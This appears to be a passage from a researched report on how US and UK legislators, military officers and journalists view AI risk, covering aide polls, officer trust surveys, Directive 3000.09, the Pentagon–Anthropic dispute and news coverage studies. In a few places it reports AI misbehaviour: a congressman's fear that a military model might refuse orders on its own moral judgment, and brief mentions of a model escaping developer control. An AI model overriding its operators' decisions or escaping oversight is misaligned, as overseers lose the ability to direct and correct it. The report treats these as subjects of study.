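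Polls of congressional aides mostly measure what they want and expect to happen, not what they know. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports a poll in which 86% said that regulating AI was a job for the government rather than private industry, including 77% of aides to Republicans. In a second poll, reported in HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, 57% wanted a combination of federal and state rules and 37% wanted only federal ones, with almost identical support for the combination in both parties. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) publicised this result in February, while the White House was pushing to block state laws. HillFaith, a website for congressional aides, gives no sample size for either poll, so the percentages may come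 from a small and unusual group.

Most senior aides don't expect Congress to act on AI. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), 25% of the 85 aides polled thought Congress was likely to override state AI rules in 2026. In the April edition of *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 11% thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework (5% of Democratic aides and 18% of Republican aides), while 43% thought it was likely to pass protections for children online. In an earlier edition, from May 2024 or before, 13% thought AI regulation was likely that year.

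The wording changed between editions, so the drop from 13% to 11% is not evidence that expectations fell. The more informative result is that expectations stayed low while attention to AI grew. An aide can understand a bill, want it to pass and still expect it to fail because the parties will not agree or the Senate will run out of time. In Kingdon's terms, the aides' doubts are about the politics stream, and teaching them more about AI would not remove the obstacles they see there.

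Members of Congress themselves have answered at least one internal survey. In November 2025, the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats, asked its members about a Republican plan to use the annual defence bill to block state AI laws, and a supermajority opposed it. Because the question was about an imminent vote, the result shows members' positions but not how much they understood.

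### Which risk they mean

Hatz and colleagues asked local officials about 17 possible effects of AI, but loss of control was not among them. The officials worried most about surveillance, which 83% expected to increase, and misinformation, which 69% expected to increase. Their support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that they would support rules meant to prevent a catastrophe.

Individual legislators have very different worries about AI, as a roundtable in Congress on 16 April 2026 showed. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes what members of a House Oversight subcommittee raised when they met AI executives, academics and businesspeople. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried that federal workers might be putting sensitive government data into chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether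 it should be illegal to use AI to make pornographic images of real people. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might prevent American forces from killing an enemy because it had judged the action immoral. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was concerned about the use of AI in the war with Iran and about how much energy AI consumes.

Others had broader fears. Dave Min, a California Democrat, thought there would be "a revolution on our hands" unless Congress prepared for AI's effects on ordinary people. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was hopeful that AI would cure diseases but did not trust Congress to pass sensible limits in time. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, instead compared one company's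 automated manufacturing to Star Trek and asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI firms.

Almost everyone in that room could have agreed that the government should regulate AI, but their concerns would have required very different bills. Addressing Timmons's worry would take a change to criminal law, and addressing Walkinshaw's would take rules on what civil servants may type into a chatbot. McGuire and Ansari may even want opposite things, since he wants military AI to carry out its orders and she may want tighter limits on those orders. McGuire fears that the AI will refuse orders, which is a kind of loss of control, although someone more worried about unlawful orders might see that refusal as a safeguard.

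The roundtable shows that members' worries vary widely, but not how common each one is. Politicians who speak in turn have a reason to raise something their colleagues have not, and a single question doesn't reveal what else concerns the person asking it. However, many members shared a worry about the AI company Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model it had released only to selected customers because it appeared able to get around conventional cybersecurity.

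By September, more members of Congress were discussing loss of control. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes members of both parties floating proposals as recent cyber incidents increased concern that developers could lose control of frontier models. The surveys of local and state officials took place years before those incidents, so they probably understate how many American politicians now think about the problem.

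The same is likely true in Britain. The 2023 survey covered subjects such as jobs, fairness and the speed of AI development, and Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* reports that 67% of MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. Some MPs have since taken up the possibility of extinction. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* describes a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel that aims to stop anyone from developing superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes an amendment, co-sponsored by 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs, that would make a minister report on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI. There seems to be no newer survey of what the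 rest think.

Members of the European Parliament have a different set of concerns. Chiappetta (2023), in *Navigating the AI frontier*, studied transcripts of hearings by the Parliament's special committee on AI to find out how its members understood bias and discrimination. In June 2026, the *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026) urged the Parliament's leaders to set up a permanent committee on AI and robotics. It mentioned bias, misinformation and system failures, but also Europe's slowness to turn research into commercial products, so the committee would have to consider both how to restrain AI companies and how to encourage more of them.

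### Why legislators differ

Legislators' party predicts their policy preferences on AI better than it predicts their fears about it. Democratic and Republican local officials expected broadly similar effects from AI, although Republicans were somewhat more pessimistic about physical health and quality of life. The parties clearly disagreed over policy, most of all on universal basic income, corporate taxes and wage subsidies, which they had fought over long before AI.

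A legislator's party is less helpful for predicting whether they want Washington or the states to regulate. In the Ohio poll, 73% of Democrats wanted federal regulation, while Republicans split between state regulation (40%), federal regulation (28%), no regulation (8%) and undecided. These percentages fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 73% would be only 11 people. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* reports that Democrats in Congress uniformly opposed a proposed moratorium on enforcing certain state AI laws. Republicans divided between defenders of states' rights and critics of large technology companies on one side, and libertarians and other opponents of regulation on the other. Democrats can consistently want a federal law and oppose suspending state laws before there is one.

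A legislator's committee work affects which AI problems they hear about most often. The Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), from a group that campaigns on AI risk, lists which committees handle which AI issues. The House Judiciary Committee, for example, has held hearings on AI and intellectual property, and one of its subcommittees covers both. Its members will probably hear more about copyright than about weapons. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, chairs a subcommittee on privacy and technology, and JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* reports her complaint that a company's model had generated "defamatory and patently false material". But politicians also seek out committees that suit their existing interests. Committee work also can't explain the differences at the April roundtable, where people at a single subcommittee's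 meeting raised at least seven different worries.

Technical background has received less study. Hatz and colleagues recorded officials' education rather than their technical background. Better-educated officials were more worried about surveillance, less worried that AI would make a great-power war more likely, and more optimistic about transport. Education was therefore associated with different worries rather than more or fewer of them, and technical training might work the same way. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI and does not favour licences for frontier AI, but another legislator with the same degree could reasonably disagree with him.

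The evidence on how constituencies influence legislators is mostly anecdotal. Walkinshaw, who worried about federal workers' chatbots, represents a northern Virginia district where many federal employees live. Any member whose district needs jobs might ask Burlison's question about attracting AI firms. Local interests can push a legislator either way, since a data centre can bring a county tax revenue but raise its residents' electricity bills. A legislator who takes up loss of control of AI is probably responding to something other than the district, such as a briefing, a news story or personal conviction.

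## How generals and defence officials see AI risk

Legislators who want to limit military AI depend on defence officials for much of what they know about it. The armed forces buy and use AI, classify information about how well it works, and advise politicians on whether restraint would help a rival. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary in June to ask how the Pentagon would limit the dangers to troops and allies if it relaxed its policy on autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies that policy to particular weapons.

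Defence officials can also act without waiting for Congress. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would supply drones and robots to all the armed services. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Congress must authorise a new command of this kind by statute. But the officials planning it wrote in an internal memo that if Congress doesn't legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

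How well a statement reflects military opinion depends on who makes it. Hegseth is a politician appointed by the president. Serving officers speak under orders, so a general who praises government policy does not necessarily agree with it. Retired officers are free to disagree, but they no longer speak for the forces, and some have business interests in defence. Anonymous surveys are therefore better evidence than speeches of what serving officers think.

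### The risks they talk about

The most ordinary worry is that a system will not work as expected. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, warned in August 2023 that language models state falsehoods with authority and that people tend to believe them. If soldiers asked a chatbot how to use a new battlefield technology, he wanted it to be right 99.999% of the time, as Public Citizen recounts. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 reflect the same worry. They require programmers to treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

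Another risk is escalation, in which a machine's error or speed starts a war or makes one worse. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) finds that writing on the subject from outside the US military is mostly negative, chiefly because of fears of accidental or inadvertent escalation, though this finding comes from a single search with a chatbot. A well-known precedent for the fear dates from 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the alert because he knew the system was new and untested. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, argues that an officer using a modern AI system might face dozens of confident alerts at once and have no time to doubt them.

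Officials also discuss the loss of human control over weapons, meaning that a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person deciding on each one. This differs from loss of control over general-purpose AI, because a drone that attacks by itself may still be doing what its commander intended. A general-purpose model could also escape its developers' control without being part of a weapon, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent that.

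Finally, having too little AI carries the risk that an adversary will get ahead. Air Chief Marshal Sir Rich Knighton, the head of Britain's armed forces, has warned that the forces must adopt AI or lose future wars. City AM's *UK defence chief* quotes him as saying that military headquarters are "people enabled by technology" and should become "technology enabled by people".

No serving American or British commander seems to have spoken publicly about loss of control over general-purpose AI. Hegseth mentioned superintelligence when he announced the new command, but according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, he listed it with cheap computing and commercial manufacturing as something that had already made precise strikes affordable. He may not have been thinking of the dangers that lead campaigners to call for a ban on superintelligence.

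### What officers trust

The most detailed surveys of American officers are by Paul Lushenko, an assistant professor at the US Army War College. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include future generals and admirals. In the experiment reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026), each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology that the US Army was using in a hypothetical large war against a peer adversary. Nine features varied at random between descriptions, including the technology's purpose and accuracy, how many civilians died and which other countries had the technology. This design, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature affects people's answers.

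After each description, the officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. He defined trust as willingness to use a technology in the belief that it will perform reliably. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports nearly 100 usable responses, which produced more than 800 ratings.

| Feature | Version described to officers | Average trust (0–1) |
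|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Lowest level tested | 0.59 |
| | Highest level tested | 0.70 |
| Control | Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| | Shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Purpose | Protecting forces | 0.66 |
| | Collecting intelligence | 0.68 |
| Regulation | By the United States | 0.66 |
| | International | 0.67 |
| Civilian deaths | Highest level tested | 0.47 |

Officers' trust in AI depended on its purpose and on human oversight. They trusted AI less when it carried out strikes than when it gathered intelligence or protected forces, and full autonomy reduced trust most when the AI carried out strikes. They also trusted manually operated systems less than systems that shared control with humans, so more human control did not always increase trust. Civilian deaths mattered most. One officer refused to trust a system that might kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save no more than two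 soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

Lushenko emphasises the officers' scepticism, but their average score fell below 0.5, the midpoint between trust and distrust, only at the highest level of civilian deaths. Even fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59. That average covers every combination of the other features, so it doesn't mean that officers would trust an inaccurate autonomous weapon.

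The study also provides less evidence about high-level decisions than its title implies. Lushenko presents it as evidence about AI that advises on strategy, but the officers read about a technology that Army forces were using in a war. The Modern War Institute article describes the same survey as one about the battlefield, which fits the survey's wording better. The sample is also not representative of the American forces. Lushenko calls it a convenience sample, meaning he surveyed people he could reach.

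In a separate experiment at the same colleges that month, described in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) randomly assigned officers to read about AI that made either tactical (battlefield) or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A fifth group read a description that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight. Compared with that group, trust was 18.8% lower for strategic AI under machine oversight and 10.5% lower for strategic AI under human oversight, although the evidence for the smaller drop was weaker.

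Officers also supported some systems more than they trusted them, especially tactical AI under machine oversight. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko says senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because their leaders describe AI as decisive in war. Even without such pressure, an officer could reasonably support a weapon she expects to fail sometimes if she thinks going without it would be worse.

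### Rank, age and experience

Rank made only a limited difference among the war college students. The difference was clearer in November 2023, when Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly if those systems contributed a lot to the mission.

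Cadets are also younger, less educated and mostly without combat experience, so this doesn't show that promotion makes people cautious. In the 2023 experiment, more educated officers trusted AI less. If today's cadets become warier as they learn more, attitudes in the forces may hardly change. If they don't, the commanders of the 2040s may tolerate more errors than today's commanders would. Lushenko surveyed each group only once, so his results fit either possibility.

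Attitudes also don't show how people will behave when a machine gives them bad advice. In May 2025, researchers tested this by asking 236 cadets at the West Point military academy to identify an imaginary target with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. One hypothesis, according to Defense One (2026), was that the pressures of battle would make military personnel more likely to trust faulty output. The results contradicted the fear that such systems will necessarily lead to more accidents. However, an imaginary task puts cadets under far less pressure than combat would.

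There is less evidence from outside the United States. Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues, who found that senior British officers judged military AI by largely the same considerations as the Americans.

None of these surveys appears to have asked about catastrophic risk or loss of control over general-purpose AI. Officers' views on those risks can't be inferred from whether they trust an autonomous drone, since those who trust it and those who don't may either think talk of extinction is absurd or be deeply worried about what AI companies are building.

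### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued in November 2012. The Pentagon last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The revised version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), assigns responsibility for developing and using such weapons and sets guidelines to make failures less likely and less harmful. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and it leaves the Pentagon to decide what judgement is appropriate.

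On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Gallego fears that the Pentagon will shorten testing or make it harder for commanders to exercise judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised version appears to be public.

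A revision could also strengthen the directive. The CSIS article argues for treating the software that connects sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, a weapon might count as under human control because an officer approves each strike, even if software found and ranked the target and gave the officer ten seconds to decide.

British policy leaves similar room for interpretation. The Ministry of Defence published detailed rules on dependable AI in 2024 and has had an ethics panel since 2021, according to its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Lushenko quotes a 2024 ministry report that said the forces must consider "meaningful human control" throughout a system's life, which is a weaker duty than guaranteeing it.

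### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one narrow limit on AI, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An analyst in GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* had thought Beijing might be reluctant to commit to this, because Washington would neither rule out using nuclear weapons first nor reduce its stockpile.

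The statement is not a treaty and gives neither country a way to check what the other does. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both can still use AI to detect an attack or recommend a response. In 1983 Petrov decided how to treat the alert, but nearly everything he knew about the supposed attack came from a machine.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who could set limits on military AI. The company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to let its Claude models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it must be free to use technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply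 Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. In March the Pentagon ordered the products removed from its systems within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in department work.

Anthropic sued in two courts, which applied different statutes and reached different results. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled largely for the company (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how the technology works, which the company could have corrected if officials had given it a chance. If she was right, the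 Pentagon made a major decision without consulting people who understood the technology better.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic, whatever its motives, had "manipulated" the product in the sense of the second statute by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling and that Anthropic was considering a further appeal. The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude, though the decision doesn't exclude it from the rest of the government. There seems to have been no later ruling.

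The Pentagon's stated objection was to a supplier imposing limits on AI, so the dispute doesn't show that it opposes all limits. To a commander, a model that might refuse a task during an operation is unreliable, much as Representative McGuire feared at the congressional roundtable. But it matters who sets the limits, because Anthropic's terms would have applied even if the Pentagon weakened Directive 3000.09, whereas allowing "any lawful purpose" leaves the Pentagon bound only by law and by policies it can rewrite itself.

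The dispute is also weak evidence of officers' opinions, because Trump and Hegseth made the main decisions and serving officers had to carry them out whether or not they agreed.

### Does safety culture make officers support safeguards?

Military safety culture might make officers natural supporters of AI safeguards, because they test equipment, plan for failure and answer for accidents. The war college results partly support this. International regulation raised trust in military AI by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI also trusted it more, although the evidence for that link was weak. Lushenko, who speaks for himself and not for the Army, has gone further by co-writing *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues, 2025).

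However, officers who trust AI more when it is regulated don't necessarily want regulation. Lushenko suggests that political approval may reassure officers partly because it protects commanders from blame when something goes wrong. An officer who thinks this way would welcome rules that let her use AI with confidence, but could still oppose rules that stopped her from using it.

Military safety practices also apply mainly to equipment the forces plan to use. Loss of control over an AI model could begin in a company's data centre, with a model the Pentagon has never bought, and testing drones would not reveal it. Officers could take weapons safety seriously and still see frontier AI as somebody else's responsibility.

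### Does competition with China make them oppose safeguards?

The opposite argument is that competition with China turns defence officials against safeguards, because any US restraint would help China. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that American defence officials describe AI as a race in which falling behind could endanger the country. Trump's order to remove barriers to deployment fits this view.

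Officers' answers fit it less well. Telling them that China or Russia had adopted a technology did not change how much they trusted it. Some felt less confident, and one reasoned that China might have developed countermeasures. This was a weak test because every scenario already involved a war with a peer adversary, and officers may have assumed that the enemy had AI whatever they were told. In the other 2023 experiment, officers who believed that foreign adoption forced the United States to follow tended to trust AI more. But this is only a correlation, and people who already trust AI may be more afraid of missing out.

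The public seems to react more strongly to competition. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons, and support rose to 53% if another country was working on them. The difference may arise because Gallup asked about support, while Lushenko's conjoint experiment asked about trust. A rival's work on AI weapons can give people a reason to support building them without making the weapons more reliable.

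Competition is also a stronger argument against some safeguards than others. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches puts neither country at much of a disadvantage, which may be why rivals could agree on it. Testing takes time, but deploying a drone that attacks its own side gives a country no advantage. Competition is a much stronger argument against pausing frontier AI development, because China might continue and the United States might be unable to tell.

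There seems to be no survey of serving officers' views on such a pause. Retired officers have taken different positions. Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in 2024 with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt about soldiers who could "sip coffee in their offices" while AI managed robots in battle. Other retired officers signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. All of them chose to speak out, so their statements don't show which view is more common among serving officers.

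## How journalists and commentators direct attention to AI risk

Voters and legislators rarely see an AI company's test results, and the armed forces classify much of what they know about military AI. Most people therefore learn about AI's risks from journalists, broadcasters and podcasters. They influence opinion by reporting facts and by choosing which subjects to cover, how to describe them and which side to take.

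### Agenda-setting, framing and elite cues

Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people think about. Editors have room for only some of the day's events. People remember an issue more easily if they see it often, and when asked what matters, they tend to name what comes to mind. Politicians also follow the news, partly to anticipate what voters will ask them. An editor can therefore draw attention to AI by covering it often, without publishing any opinion about it.

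Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* that 40% of articles about AI's harms in American outlets slightly to the right of centre covered economic, social or environmental damage, compared with 26% in outlets further to the right. Readers of the outlets further to the right come across stories about lost jobs less often, so they may think less about job losses, though the study measured only coverage, not its effect on readers.

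Framing influences what kind of problem people think AI is. The details a journalist chooses to include suggest a cause, and the cause suggests who should fix it. Allaham and his co-authors found that right-wing outlets covered AI bias through stories such as Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against non-white applicants. The Gemini story suggests that technology companies are pushing their politics on users, and the mortgage story suggests that regulators should enforce civil rights law. Comparisons have a similar effect. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that the three newspapers in one study often compared AI to nuclear weapons, which may lead readers to think of treaties and inspections.

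An elite cue is a signal from a trusted politician, commentator or expert that people use to form a view without studying the issue. A conservative who has never thought about superintelligence might support banning it because Steve Bannon, a former aide to President Trump, wants a ban. The conservative assumes that Bannon shares his values and knows more about the subject. Cues are less helpful when trusted people disagree. Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI, so a Republican who trusts both men has to choose between them. A cue can also backfire, since a Democrat may oppose the ban out of dislike for Bannon.

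### What AI news covers

Allaham and his co-authors collected 31,252 articles about AI that news sites in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an OpenAI model to identify the harms mentioned in each article, and it found at least one harm in about 40% of the articles (12,385). The table shows how many of these articles mentioned each type of harm. An article could mention several types.

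| Type of harm | All US outlets | All UK outlets | US left-wing outlets | US right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental | 37% | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks | 31% | 38% | 36% | 43% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | 21% | 25% | 36% |
| Misinformation | 20% | 18% | 22% | 21% |

Loss of control doesn't have its own row because the researchers included it in a broader category, unsafe or faulty AI systems, which appeared in 20% of the American articles. That category covers everything from chatbots that make mistakes to AI that wipes out humanity, so at most about 20% of the articles discussed loss of control. On this topic, right-wing outlets wrote about extinction and losing control of civilisation, while left-wing outlets concentrated on weaknesses such as ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails. This comparison is based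 on selected examples rather than a count, and only about 460 of the articles came from right-wing outlets.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) does count existential risk separately, in 16,312 articles from 27 countries over the same period. Existential risk came fifth of the six types of risk compared, ahead of only environmental harm. The ranking is rough, because the AI model that sorted the articles agreed with human readers much less often than in the six-country study. The articles also predate the fight over data centres, so environmental harm may no longer be last.

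Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, found that American news is gloomier about other subjects than about AI. They compared articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. But among articles from the same North American outlets that mentioned AI only in passing, or matched the search by accident, 41% were negative. When a legislator reads a worrying American story about AI, its tone may therefore reflect how American journalists cover most subjects rather than particular alarm about AI.

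North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to contain a cautionary lesson. The gap fell to five points once the researchers accounted for negative tone. This adjustment may understate the gap, because warning readers about AI usually makes an article sound negative.

The newest figures come from *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a study by the media-monitoring company CARMA of 6,006 articles published in 45 countries and territories between January and June 2026. Positive coverage made up 47%, down from 57% in CARMA's 2025 study. The earlier study covered only 37 markets, so the change in countries may explain some of the fall. The most common story was still that AI makes businesses more productive. Calls for guardrails came second, followed by AI as a trustworthy partner and the race between the United States and China.

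Sanchis also sorted objections to AI by subject. A vague category called "ethical concerns" made up 32%, job losses 13%, monopoly power 9% and military use 8%. The environment made up only 4%, despite anger over data centres in the United States. This is probably because the sample was global and ended in June. Catastrophe was not a separate category. CARMA tracked "AI as an existential threat" as one of 16 storylines, but it was not among the top four.

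These studies all suggest that catastrophe receives less coverage than ordinary harms, and that much AI news is about business. But counting articles gives a front-page investigation the same weight as a short item about a product, so it can understate the importance of a few stories that nearly every legislator reads.

### Who gets quoted

Company executives dominate AI news. According to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, chief executives made up 43% of the leading groups of commentators in 2025, and Sanchis found that their share was nearly 50% in the first six months of 2026. OpenAI's Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders in 2025, and Elon Musk received 27%. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* found that people from the technology industry had a disproportionate influence on New York Times coverage between January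 and March 2024.

This pattern is older than ChatGPT. A 2018 study of British news found that a third of articles about AI relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Nearly 60% of all the articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements.

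A reporter on deadline depends on a company's staff for information about its AI systems, much as the regulator in McCarty's model depends on the firm. Executives can use this dependence to frame AI as a source of growth, which would make protecting that growth look like the regulator's job.

Coverage that quotes industry can be alarming as well as optimistic. In 2023, heads of AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This helps explain why critics complain both that AI coverage repeats company hype and that it frightens people. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes the second complaint, citing an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 that found many were sensational and focused on warnings. Both complaints can be true, since an article may have an alarming headline and also quote the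 company that built the product.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely and keep control. The institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

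The signatories were an unusual mix. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) named Bannon, who hosts the programme *War Room*, and the talk-radio host Glenn Beck alongside the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The institute's account of the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and the retired admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other signatories include the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Prince Harry.

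Several news reports repeat these names. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* includes Rice, and Futurism's *Steves Unite* includes Wozniak and Beck. These reports may not be independent confirmation, because the journalists may all have used the same list. Reuters cites the organisers as its source for the signatures of Bannon and Beck.

People signed for different reasons. The actor Stephen Fry said superintelligence would be a power that people "could neither understand nor control". Fellow actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes money from advertising. Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, although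 the statement is a call for a prohibition. Hardin gives no explanation from Bannon or Beck for signing.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Bannon and Beck also endorsed a broader declaration of AI policy priorities, along with left-wing figures such as Senator Bernie Sanders and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. Its aims included keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. The newspaper notes that such allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears, so they may not support a frontier AI bill that did nothing about jobs or children.

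Media figures on both the left and the right disagree among themselves about AI. Bannon and Beck want to stop superintelligence, while the libertarian magazine *Reason* supports data centres. A 2023 editorial in the science journal *Nature* expressed concern about AI but argued that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms.

A coalition this broad could help keep the statement from becoming a partisan cause, because people in both parties can find someone they trust on the list. The Future of Life Institute also lists coverage by outlets with different audiences, including Fox, CBS, The Guardian and The Washington Post. But neither the signatures nor the coverage shows that anyone changed their mind. In a poll the institute published, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but the poll can't measure the statement's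 effect because the two came out at the same time.

The poll also shows how campaigners can stretch a result. Only 5% of respondents supported the current, unregulated pace of development, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed on that basis that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But the other 95% may have included people who had no opinion or wanted only light rules.

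AI safety groups also back videos by online influencers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. This makes it harder to tell a commentator's own view from an organised campaign, and viewers may give an influencer's warning more weight if they don't know who backed it.

### Whether public attention leads Congress

Legislators might respond to the press directly or to the public's reaction to it. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested both possibilities using about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keywords to find messages that framed AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or international competition.

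Schiff first compared the groups in pairs. In simplified form, his model for the public and Congress was

Cₜ = a + bPₜ + eₜ

where Cₜ is the number of congressional tweets about AI in week t, Pₜ is the number of public tweets in the same week, and eₜ is everything else. He modelled e with a method called ARIMA, which allows for trends and for weeks that resemble the weeks before them. Without this step, any two subjects that both became more popular between 2017 and 2019 could seem related. The number b shows how much congressional tweeting rose in weeks when the public tweeted more. The table gives the result for an increase of one standard deviation, a typical week-to-week variation, in public tweets.

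| Subject of tweets | Congressional tweets in an average week | Increase when the public tweeted more | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.7 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.3 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 2.0 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.8 | 4% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The p-values for AI in general and for innovation were below 0.05, but those for ethics and competition were not.

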